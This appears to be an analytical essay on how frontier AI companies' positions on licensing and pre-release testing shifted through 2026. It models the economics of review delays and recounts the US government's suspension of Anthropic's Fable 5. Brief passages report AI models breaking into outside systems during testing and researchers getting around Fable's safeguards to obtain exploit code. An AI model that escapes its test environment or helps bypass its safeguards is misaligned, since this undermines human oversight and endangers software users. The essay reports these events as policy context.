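OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was meanwhile giving his own money to Leading the Future, a political group active on AI policy. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on June 1, 2026, OpenAI said that he and his wife had supported the group in a personal capacity and that the company did not direct it or know about its operations. OpenAI also said it had not donated to candidates or to super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums for political campaigns. Legislators could still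 reasonably have asked how much weight to give Brockman's spending.

### June 2026: mandatory tests, with and without a power to block

Within about a week of each other in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for mandatory tests of models before release, but they disagreed about what should happen if a model did badly.

OpenAI published first, on June 3. In its *OpenAI public policy agenda* (2026), the company asked Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable ones. It also supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but only until Congress could pass a comprehensive framework that would override state laws aimed at the same risks.

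*A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), a longer OpenAI document that accompanied the agenda, proposed to build the federal framework on what the state laws had in common and to make CAISI the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, the proposal's central requirement was that CAISI evaluate a model before release, but the agency could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

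If the law gave CAISI 30 days to test a model, the developer would have to wait during that time, as it would under licensing. But CAISI could only report an alarming finding, not block the release, and the developer could release the model on day 31 even if testing was unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every frontier release. It also noted that OpenAI had left "severe risk" undefined, although several duties depended on it.

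Some people thought the missing power was an advantage. Dean Ball, who co-wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, called the plan reasonable in a comment that thezvi quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. He argued that having a civilian agency do the testing, mostly without classified procedures, was the way to stop it from becoming a licensing regime. He contrasted this with President Trump's June order, which classified part of the process.

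Amodei went further the following week. He wrote that AI companies should no longer face only transparency rules, and that the government should treat frontier models more like cars, aircraft or drugs. He took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. Anthropic's proposal had these main parts:

- A qualified outside tester would have to examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
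- The government could "block or deter" a model's release if the tests showed unacceptable risks in those areas. The law would have to protect developers from arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.
- The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government had authorised and inspected.
- Developers would have to protect their model files from theft, test their own defences regularly and report serious incidents promptly.

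Amodei added that the government should be able to reverse a release. He thought even stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to threaten humanity as a whole, but that it was too early to design them.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that Amodei's proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, so he was not simply endorsing a rule that the government was about to pass anyway. In an order earlier that month, Trump had asked only for voluntary access to models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New* also drew this contrast.

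The aircraft comparison suggests full licensing, because a manufacturer cannot sell a new type of airliner until the regulator has certified it. But a power to "block or deter" a release, in Amodei's words, could mean either that every developer waits for approval or that the government steps in only when the tests go badly. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated that autumn took the second approach, since the Department of Commerce would have had to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a release. Anthropic thus asked for a stronger government power than OpenAI did, but it did not ask for licensing.

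### July 2026: Hassabis proposes a standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a third design, according to TechCentral. It was an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by the securities industry that polices American brokers under government oversight. The AI laboratories would fund the new organisation and the US government would back it. Independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community.

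Hassabis wanted frontier developers to begin by voluntarily submitting their models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test for cyber and biological risks and for deceptive or independent behaviour. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

The second stage would be both licensing in the full sense and model approval, because a government-backed body would have to pass each new frontier model before release. Hassabis wanted the rule to cover open and closed models from any country but exempt start-ups and academic systems. He did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to its tests. If it could not, the rule would bind American companies but not some of their competitors.

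The heads of several rival companies welcomed the framework within a day. Satya Nadella of Microsoft called it "an important piece", and Elon Musk of xAI called it "a thoughtful framework overall" and a good starting point. Altman, who had argued earlier that month for an international forum led by the United States, signalled his support.

These were endorsements of a general plan, and a chief executive can welcome its voluntary first stage without committing the company to the second. Altman's support still stands out because fourteen months earlier he had called a "heavy-handed" form of prior approval disastrous. The two positions are compatible if he objected mainly to who would run the process and how, but he did not make that distinction in either statement.

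Amodei agreed with the direction but wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. TechCentral repeated Axios's judgment that the heads of the laboratories now agreed Washington should regulate them and differed mainly on "who holds the authority". That was true of the leading closed laboratories, but Meta had not joined them.

### The objections from open-weight supporters

In the summer of 2026 a coalition of 25 companies, investors and foundations published a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The coalition included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Dell and Palantir, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. Legislators were debating restrictions after Chinese companies released capable open models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that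 legislators should avoid "premature restrictions on open models" that would stifle competition or push innovation overseas.

The signatories acknowledged that open weights carried distinct risks but argued against a ban. They said outside researchers can inspect an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards, whereas users of a closed model all depend on one company. They also argued that open models help start-ups and smaller companies compete with the largest developers.

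The letter was about restrictions on open models, so a company could sign it and still favour licences for closed ones. Microsoft seems to have been in roughly that position, because that summer Nadella had welcomed a plan whose second stage would also cover open models. IBM's signature was consistent with its stated opposition to licensing in 2023.

Meta's objection went beyond open weights. The company opposed any government review before release, arguing that a month's delay could cost the United States its lead. That argument would apply equally to a closed model.

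When the letter appeared, The News International reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed it. OpenAI later said in its September essay that it had signed.

### September 2026: OpenAI asks for binding rules

In his September 9, 2026 essay *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned in December. AI models from several developers, including OpenAI, had got into outside computer systems during testing, and The Business Times reported that these incidents had prompted calls for tighter regulation. Lehane's requirements would depend on a model's capabilities and cover common testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting.

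Lehane wanted the rules to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. He wrote that start-ups and small developers should be exempt and that the rules should not entrench incumbents or be used to restrict open weights. Such rules would put most of their direct costs on OpenAI and its closest competitors.

Lehane was much less specific about stopping a model. He wanted governments to set shared standards for "when and how development should slow or stop", and said that OpenAI would halt work on systems it could not make safe. But he did not ask for governments to have the power to block a release. OpenAI's commitment to stop rested on its own safety policy, which the company can change.

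He also announced support for four California bills, two of which Governor Gavin Newsom signed the same day, according to The Business Times. SB 813 set up a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks, and AB 1405 created registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. The other two dealt with chatbots used by children and screening orders for synthetic DNA. None of the four would require a frontier developer to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

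Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. The company had also become friendlier to state legislation. Lehane wrote that states should fill the gap until Congress acted, and listed the independent audits in a Massachusetts frontier safety bill among the measures OpenAI supported. He hoped states would converge on similar rules that Congress could later adopt, which he called "reverse federalism".

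In June OpenAI asked for the federal framework to displace state laws on frontier safety. In September it still preferred national standards, and Lehane did not withdraw the request. But he added that agreement among states should not mean "freezing requirements in place".

### November 30, 2026: law or agreement among laboratories

On the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Amodei and OpenAI published competing proposals within hours of each other.

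Amodei proposed five rules. The first would require developers to assess the risks of models they train or use internally, as well as those they release. The second would require testing by government agencies or by "third-party organizations they license", as quoted in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That rule would license third-party testers rather than developers. The third would place outside evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees.

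The fourth rule would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Because the wait is fixed in advance, it would delay developers without giving a regulator any discretion. Anthropic planned to try a 14-day version on itself, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

The fifth rule, the strongest, would let the government block a model's training or deployment once it passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This goes further than Anthropic's June proposal, which covered only releases, and begins to resemble the training approvals in *Certified Safe*. A developer would have to show that its safeguards had kept up before it could continue.

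Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, whereas OpenAI in June had supported replacing state rules on the same risks. He wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they had followed every rule, so Anthropic's proposal would not give incumbents a licence they could use as a defence in court.

Altman and Brockman set out OpenAI's ideas in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how much more capable than people superintelligence should become, and wanted developers to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

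They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It also noted that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

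Diario TI wrote that OpenAI's plan differed from Amodei's mainly in who decides. OpenAI relied on standards that laboratories would agree among themselves, and did not say who would verify them or what would happen to a company that broke them. The thresholds in the two plans look alike, but Amodei wanted legislation that would give the government power to enforce them.

OpenAI's essay did not withdraw its September request to Congress. Lehane had written then that industry standards would complement federal law, not replace it, and Altman and Brockman did not contradict this. They argued that shared standards were necessary because a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind, as OpenAI believed it had when it paused work on its most capable models in September.

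Altman and Brockman also wrote in the essay that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of humanity's future to it. In 2023 they and Sutskever had written that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. The two statements are compatible, since a company can promise not to build something without being able to stop others from building it. But they show that OpenAI's emphasis had moved from the difficulty of stopping to the conditions for going ahead.

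### Positions by company and date

The table lists each company's position on a particular rule. "Yes" in the fourth column means the government, or a body it backed, could have kept a model off the market before any harm occurred. A right to sue for damages afterward does not count.

| Date | Company | Instrument | Could government block a release? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Agency that issues and revokes licences | Yes | Proposed it |
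| 2023 | Microsoft | Licences for highly capable models and data centres | Yes | Proposed it |
| 2023 | Google | Oversight by existing agencies | No general power over models | Preferred it to a new AI agency |
| 2023 | IBM | Licensing of models | Yes | Opposed it and preferred rules on uses |
| 2023 | Meta | Licensing of models | Yes | Had taken no position |
| 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | California's SB 1047 | No | Opposed it |
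| 2024 | Anthropic | California's SB 1047 | No | Sought changes, then gave cautious support |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | "Heavy-handed" prior approval | Yes | Altman called it "disastrous" |
| 2025 to early 2026 | Anthropic | State transparency laws | No | Supported them |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Mandatory tests by CAISI | No | Proposed it |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Mandatory outside tests | Yes | Proposed it |
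| July 2026 | Google DeepMind | Standards body | Not at first, but yes in the second stage | Hassabis proposed it; the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably |
| Summer 2026 | Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM | Restrictions on open-weight models | Depends on the restriction | Opposed "premature" ones |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Mandatory national safety rules | Not requested | Proposed them |
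| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic | Draft federal bill | Yes, with a judge's agreement | Proposed it |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Tests and capability thresholds | Yes, and training too | Proposed them |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Shared limits on superintelligence | No government role specified | Proposed them |

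## What a licence would be worth to a leading developer, and what delay would cost

Most of the rules that AI companies proposed or resisted after 2023 would have applied only to the largest developers. That gives us less reason to expect the leaders to want a licence, because a licence raises an established firm's profits by reducing its rivals' sales. If small rivals are exempt, the leaders pay the cost of complying and get little protection in return.

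Training a model costs a great deal, but answering one more question costs very little, so a developer's average cost falls as it gains customers. For this reason, Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, expected a few firms to set the price of the most capable models, while many others competed hard to sell less capable ones.

Salop and Scheffman modelled a similar market, in which a costly rule can profit a large firm by holding back small rivals and so raising the price. But if a licence exempts the small rivals and adds $2 to the cost of each of the large firm's 100 units, the price does not change and the large firm earns $200 less.

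### Where the threshold falls

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would set a high threshold for coverage. It would cover only developers whose models took more than 10^25 computing operations to train and that either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or $500 million about every six days, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). OpenAI and Hassabis also wanted to exempt start-ups.

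Such a threshold leaves out nearly all the firms that sell cheaper, less capable models, but it could still hold back a firm growing towards it. Suppose testing, reporting and security work cost every covered developer $50 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), and at that rate it would spend less than a thousandth of its revenue on this work. A firm that had just reached $500 million a year in revenue would spend a tenth.

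If the smaller firm kept 50 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it would need another $100 million in sales to be as well off as it was just under the line. It might prefer to turn customers away, keep its training runs small or sell itself to a company that the rule already covered. Vipra and Korinek argue more generally that complying with rules involves large fixed costs, which big companies can afford more easily, so a heavy burden can entrench a monopoly whatever the rule's supporters intend.

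Anthropic's framework would offset part of this advantage because it ties penalties to a company's global revenue. If the fine were 1 percent of revenue (the framework gives no rate), the smaller firm would owe $5 million and Anthropic, at its third-quarter pace, would owe about $670 million.

A threshold based only on what a model can do would protect the leaders better. Anthropic expects that training a dangerous model may come to need less computing power, and suggests that governments might then define coverage by a model's capabilities. If governments also dropped the revenue and spending conditions, a small team that found a cheap way to match the leaders would need the regulator's clearance as soon as it succeeded. Incumbents have most reason to fear this kind of newcomer, and the thresholds that companies have actually proposed would exempt it.

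### Computing power as an existing barrier

The price of computing power already limits entry, much as a licence would. In 2017 the most expensive training run cost about $600,000, according to *Certified Safe*. By 2024 the most capable models cost more than $100 million each, and the trend pointed to $1 billion by 2027. The amount of computation in the largest runs had been growing more than fourfold a year. Vipra and Korinek point out that cost estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one, so the cost of entry is higher than they suggest.

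A developer also has to run the model for its customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, according to The Indian Express. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. It will also pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it ordered is running. Those monthly payments would reach $50 million, the illustrative cost of a year's compliance, in about twelve hours.

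In November Anthropic put its total contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Few firms could make commitments near this scale, and those that can are unlikely to be put off by the cost of tests and lawyers. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reported that Meta, for example, was trying to raise up to $95 billion from investors in the autumn of 2026. A licence would add little to the obstacles facing such a company.

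Waiting for a licence could hurt a well-funded newcomer more than an established developer, which can go on selling its previous model while it waits. A newcomer with its first model has nothing to sell. If it rents $100 million of computing power a month, a 30-day review costs it $100 million before it has any customers, unless it can use the machines for something else. This gives incumbents an advantage, though a modest one compared with the billions the newcomer has already had to raise.

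The capital barrier might not last, and a leader that expected it to fall would value a licence as insurance. Vipra and Korinek thought computing power in 2023 cost too little to deter new firms for long from matching the models that already existed. They thought the serious barrier was to building larger and more capable models. They also describe a leaked memo in which a Google engineer claimed in May 2023 that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting defence against open-source developers. Researchers later found that small models trained on the outputs of larger ones could imitate the larger models' answers to general questions but lacked their breadth and depth.

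### Rivals outside the rule

Mozilla estimated that downloadable models are about four months behind the frontier. Customers who can accept that lag can already download one, so a licence would increase the leaders' pricing power only if it also kept these models away from customers.

Radio shows what a licence can be worth when there is no such alternative. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves, concludes that the system enriched licence holders by creating "quasi-monopolies". Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interfering, so a licence for one shuts out the other. A safety licence for AI does not shut out competitors in this way, because any developer that passes the tests can have one.

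Wheeler also describes how hard it was to keep unlicensed broadcasters off the air, even with vehicles that could trace a signal to its source. One pirate station his agency shut down was an ordinary laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expected "pirate AI" to be possible too, because anyone can download and modify an open model, and he thought this would leave a "huge hole" in the protection a licence gave. An AI model running on a private computer also sends out no signal for an inspector to trace.

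The models that Wheeler called "good enough" for many uses were much weaker than the leading ones when he wrote. That gap has mattered less since then, and the strongest open models now come largely from companies that an American regulator cannot easily reach. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, argues that broad access makes AI more secure than technological barriers do. TechCentral reported in July 2026 that he had published his company's latest model openly.

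In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before its planned public share sale, Anthropic warned investors that stricter regulation in the United States and other Western countries may let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster (summarised in Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*). It also warned that rivals could cheaply copy its models through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers.

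The usual argument that delay helps foreign rivals catch up applies less to those that rely on distillation. A competitor that learns by questioning Anthropic's model cannot begin until Anthropic releases it, so a 30-day review would delay them both. A competitor that makes its own advances would use those 30 days to catch up, and could cut a four-month lead to about three. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from copying.

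A government could also aim the rule at users by barring models from the American market until they passed the tests, as the second stage of Hassabis's plan would. American cloud companies and large businesses would probably obey, even if hobbyists did not, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would lose some of their cheapest competitors at home. That could be worth a great deal to them, and this version of licensing comes closest to the protection Stigler had in mind. It would not protect them in other countries, where customers could still choose an unapproved model.

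### What waiting would cost

An exemption for existing products would quickly lose its value in AI because the leading model changes so often. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the median time a model spent in the lead was about seven weeks up to June 2026. A developer that wanted to stay near the front would have to return to the regulator several times a year, and each review would delay the product it most wanted to sell.

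In an illustrative case with round numbers, a developer releases four models a year, each of which adds $12 billion to its yearly revenue, and a review delays each release by 30 days, or about a twelfth of a year.

Cost per release = $12 billion × 1/12 = $1 billion

Cost per year = 4 × $1 billion = $4 billion

The developer never recovers this money. A customer who starts paying in July instead of June never pays for June, and because every later release is also a month late, revenue stays a month behind where it would have been.

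The $12 billion figure is plausible for the fastest-growing developer. Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. By the third quarter, its quarterly revenue was about $12 billion higher, equivalent to an extra $48 billion a year, or as much as four of the hypothetical releases would add. But Anthropic also gained from new customers and extra computing capacity, so only part of the growth came from better models. A developer growing more slowly would lose less from the same delay.

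Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, since a company that sells less spends less on serving customers. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. But that share probably includes training, which a late release does not make cheaper, and Anthropic has to pay for much of its capacity whether it uses it or not. If a developer's savings were between zero and half of the lost revenue, the four reviews would reduce its profit by $2 billion to $4 billion.

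To recover a cost of $2 billion to $4 billion, a developer with $60 billion in yearly revenue would have to charge 3 to 7 percent more without losing customers. That is a fairly small increase, and a licence that kept one strong competitor out of the market could well make it possible. But a competitor strong enough to matter either has the money for a licence or, if it is foreign, may not need one. The developer would then bear the cost with no gain to offset it.

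#### Longer waits and earlier ones

The result depends heavily on the length of the wait. The illustrative developer would lose $8 billion a year in revenue with a 60-day wait and $24 billion with a 180-day wait. Reviews can lengthen after an industry has accepted them. *Certified Safe* recounts that the 1938 law on drug safety gave the US Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject a new drug. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress raised the limit to 180 days in 1962. A developer that agreed to a 30-day review would have to consider that the period might be extended after an AI disaster.

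Approval before training could cost more than approval before release, because the delays can add up. If the regulator reviews only finished models, the developer can build the next one during the review, and each release is 30 days late. If the developer cannot begin the next model until the regulator has finished reviewing the last one, the first release is 30 days late, the second 60, the third 90 and the fourth 120. Over the four releases, the developer loses ten months of extra revenue, or about $10 billion, instead of four months.

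In November 2026, Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for models used to build their successors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan built around AI that improves AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A rule that covered only releases would let a developer use its new model internally from the first day, whereas the November proposal would restrict the activity that Anthropic regards as most important to its future.

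### Reasons the cost could be smaller

Developers already test their models before release, and a regulator could review them at the same time. If 20 days of a 30-day review overlapped with those tests, the licence would delay each release by only 10 days, at a cost of about $330 million. For the two to overlap, the developer would have to hand over a nearly finished model and avoid changing it much afterwards.

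Anthropic's June framework would probably cause even less waiting. The outside evaluator would mainly review the developer's latest risk report, due every six months, and would not have to clear each model before release. One of the framework's enforcement options could still cause delay. Under it, the developer would be in violation if the evaluator had too little time or access to review properly, and the regulator could then ask for a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem. That ban could last much longer than the time the developer saved by hurrying the evaluator.

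An equal wait for all the leading developers also has little effect on competition among them. Suppose developer A would release the best model on June 1 and developer B would overtake it on July 20, giving A a seven-week lead. If both have to wait 30 days, A leads from July 1 to August 19, which is still seven weeks. If only A has to wait, it leads from July 1 to July 20 and loses 30 of its 49 days in the lead.

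Delay costs a developer less when its rivals have to wait equally long. Part of the $12 billion that a new model brings in comes from customers who leave a rival, and the rest is new spending. Suppose two-thirds comes from rivals. When everyone's releases are a month late, a developer wins those customers a month later but also keeps its own customers a month longer before they leave for a rival's next model, so the two effects roughly cancel. That leaves only the delay to the $4 billion of new spending, and the cost of a 30-day wait falls from $1 billion to about $330 million.

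A careful estimate of the burden on a leading developer is therefore well below the simple figure, perhaps a few hundred million dollars per release for a short wait. The estimate is this low only if the regulator takes about as long to review every company's models and customers don't leave for models that are exempt from the wait. Open-weight models, which are four months behind the frontier, are a poor substitute for some customers but a good one for others.

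#### How quickly customers leave

A late release does less harm to a developer if its customers find it hard to switch suppliers. *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an analyst note from the investment-research firm PitchBook, argued that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, loses half its value within six to twelve months, but that switching costs last. Its example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which accounted for 54 percent of the business market for AI coding and which customers had built into their own systems. Those customers would probably not leave over a delay of a few weeks.

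Anthropic's third-quarter results suggest that customers do respond to the quality of the models, at least in how much they spend. The company's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, but rose by only 45 percent in the third. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period in which Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's. He also mentions worries about how one model retained customers' data, and claims that usage dips in summer, so weaker models cannot be held responsible for the whole slowdown. Even in what Mowshowitz calls a rough patch, quarterly revenue rose by more than $5 billion.

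Anthropic also chose to delay the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A developer can evidently survive a month's delay, even when its rivals do not pause. But Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

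The prospectus is also the best evidence of how the company's own lawyers and managers assessed the rules it was asking for. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that the rules could "slow our growth relative to competitors" and affect when the company released new models. A prospectus lists everything that might go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, but it does not list the ways regulation might help. The warning therefore shows that Anthropic saw a cost its competitors might escape, but not that it expected to lose on balance.

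### Which leading developers could still gain

Licensing would affect incumbents differently depending on how they distribute their models. If a regulator demanded stronger proof of safety for open-weight models because nobody can recall them, it would remove some of the closed developers' cheapest competition. It would also take away the benefit Meta expected from publishing its models. As Vipra and Korinek describe it, outside developers would build on Meta's work, and their improvements would help Meta's business, above all advertising.

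A developer that already does much of what the licence requires would also gain an advantage over one that does not. If the tests and reports cost $50 million a year and a company already spends $40 million on them, the licence costs it another $10 million and costs an unprepared rival $50 million. That $40 million advantage is small for companies of this size. It would be larger if the rival had to postpone its releases while it hired people and set up tests, since a month's delay costs far more than the tests do.

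Companies also differ in how long they could wait for a licence. Google designs its own AI chips and makes large profits from advertising, so a slow review would be an irritation. A company that depends on selling its latest model, and has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing capacity, needs its revenue to keep growing. Anthropic has made large commitments too, but it is less exposed to delay because it had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, by Mowshowitz's estimate. A smaller frontier developer with similar contracts and less cash would have more to fear from a licence than either Google or Anthropic.

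A review that slows everyone down favours whichever company has the most customers at the time and hurts a company that is about to release something better. It is hard for a developer to know in advance which of these it will be. In mid-2023 Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader and described Anthropic as one of the companies behind it. Three years later Anthropic had quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, and OpenAI had gained ground on it within a single quarter. Congress takes longer than a quarter to pass a law, so a company that lobbied for a licence to protect its lead could lose that lead before the licence took effect, and the licence would then protect a competitor.

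## Why the regulator's discretion matters, and why positions changed in 2026

The burden of a licence depends partly on who can refuse it. A leading developer might accept a 30-day wait if its rivals had to wait as long. It has more to fear from an official who can extend the wait, add conditions or withdraw permission without giving a reason. In the spring and summer of 2026, American officials used this kind of power over AI models without any licensing law. After that, a company that opposed licensing could no longer assume that it would be free to release its models if no licensing law passed.

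### How a regulator can hold up a developer

A hold-up problem arises when a company spends money it cannot get back, and someone whose cooperation it needs then uses this to demand better terms. Suppose a developer can spend $1 billion to train a model that will earn $3 billion after running costs. If the regulator refuses a licence, the model earns nothing. Before training, the developer would agree to conditions that cost up to $2 billion, because it would still break even. After training, it would agree to conditions that cost almost $3 billion, because it cannot recover the $1 billion by refusing.

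The regulator could therefore wait until the model was finished and impose conditions costing $2.5 billion. The developer would comply and end up $500 million worse off than if it had never trained the model. A developer that expects this will not train the model, even if cheaper conditions would have suited both sides. A regulator might act this way out of caution or under pressure after an accident, without being hostile to the developer.

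The economists Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller studied this problem in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), which covers telephone companies in five countries. A telephone company cannot move its cables abroad, and many voters are its customers, so politicians have reason to hold its prices below what it needs to recover its investment. Levy and Spiller argued that private companies will invest where the law limits the regulator's discretion, those limits are hard to change, and courts or another independent body enforce them. In Britain, for example, the regulator could change British Telecom's licence only with the company's consent or a ruling from the competition authority.

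The airlines Stigler described had a regulator that kept newcomers out for decades. Levy and Spiller's work suggests that a company should not count on such protection. An official with the discretion to favour a company can also harm it, and a later official may choose to do so.

AI developers are less exposed than telephone companies in some ways. A developer can use its chips for another model, and it has to invest again every few months, so a government that wants more AI investment has a reason to treat it well. But a model that leads the field for only a few weeks loses much of its value during a dispute, so the regulator can put pressure on its developer by delaying a decision. The regulator could use that pressure to change the model's safeguards, its customers or even what it says about politics.

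Some companies might prefer a regulator with wide discretion. According to thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the policy analyst Neil Chilson argued that informal restrictions favour the well connected and can be worse than formal rules. A well-connected developer could gain from such restrictions, at least until the government changed.

### How Washington took control of releases in 2026

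In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. It wanted to add more companies, but the White House asked it not to, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Shakeel Hashim discusses in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials seem to have feared that the model's abilities would reach the wrong people. The government was also a customer, and officials worried that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve both it and more companies.

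No law specifically allowed the White House to stop Anthropic. Hashim wrote that the company could in theory have ignored the request, but that doing so would have damaged an already poor relationship. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

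#### The June executive order

The White House then worked on an executive order about testing, which Trump signed on June 2. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives.

The order made review voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but it gave developers little they could rely on. Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer might therefore not know in advance whether the government would want to review its model. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government.

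The disclaimer applied to only one section of the order, and it did not forbid officials to use powers they already had under other laws. They used such powers ten days later.

#### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It was built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a few trusted organisations could use, but had much stronger safeguards. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. The law firm article on Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

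The government did not publish the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the legal basis was probably a 2018 law that lets the department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department had often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. The directive therefore imposed licensing on one company's models after their release.

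The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said its own tests showed that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could do the same. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government and others, but it still received the order.

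Officials gave different accounts of what would end the suspension. David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem so that Fable could return, according to InfoQ (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems. Anthropic could work on the safety problem but could do little about the government's security.

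Earlier statements had not helped Anthropic predict the order either. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball points out that Sacks had compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Mythos in capability and praised OpenAI for releasing it widely. The voluntary testing programme did not exist yet. Ball still thought Anthropic had been naive to release Fable without explicit approval, given its political disputes with the administration.

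The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, about 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to some new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reports. "Alignment" could cover much more than computer security.

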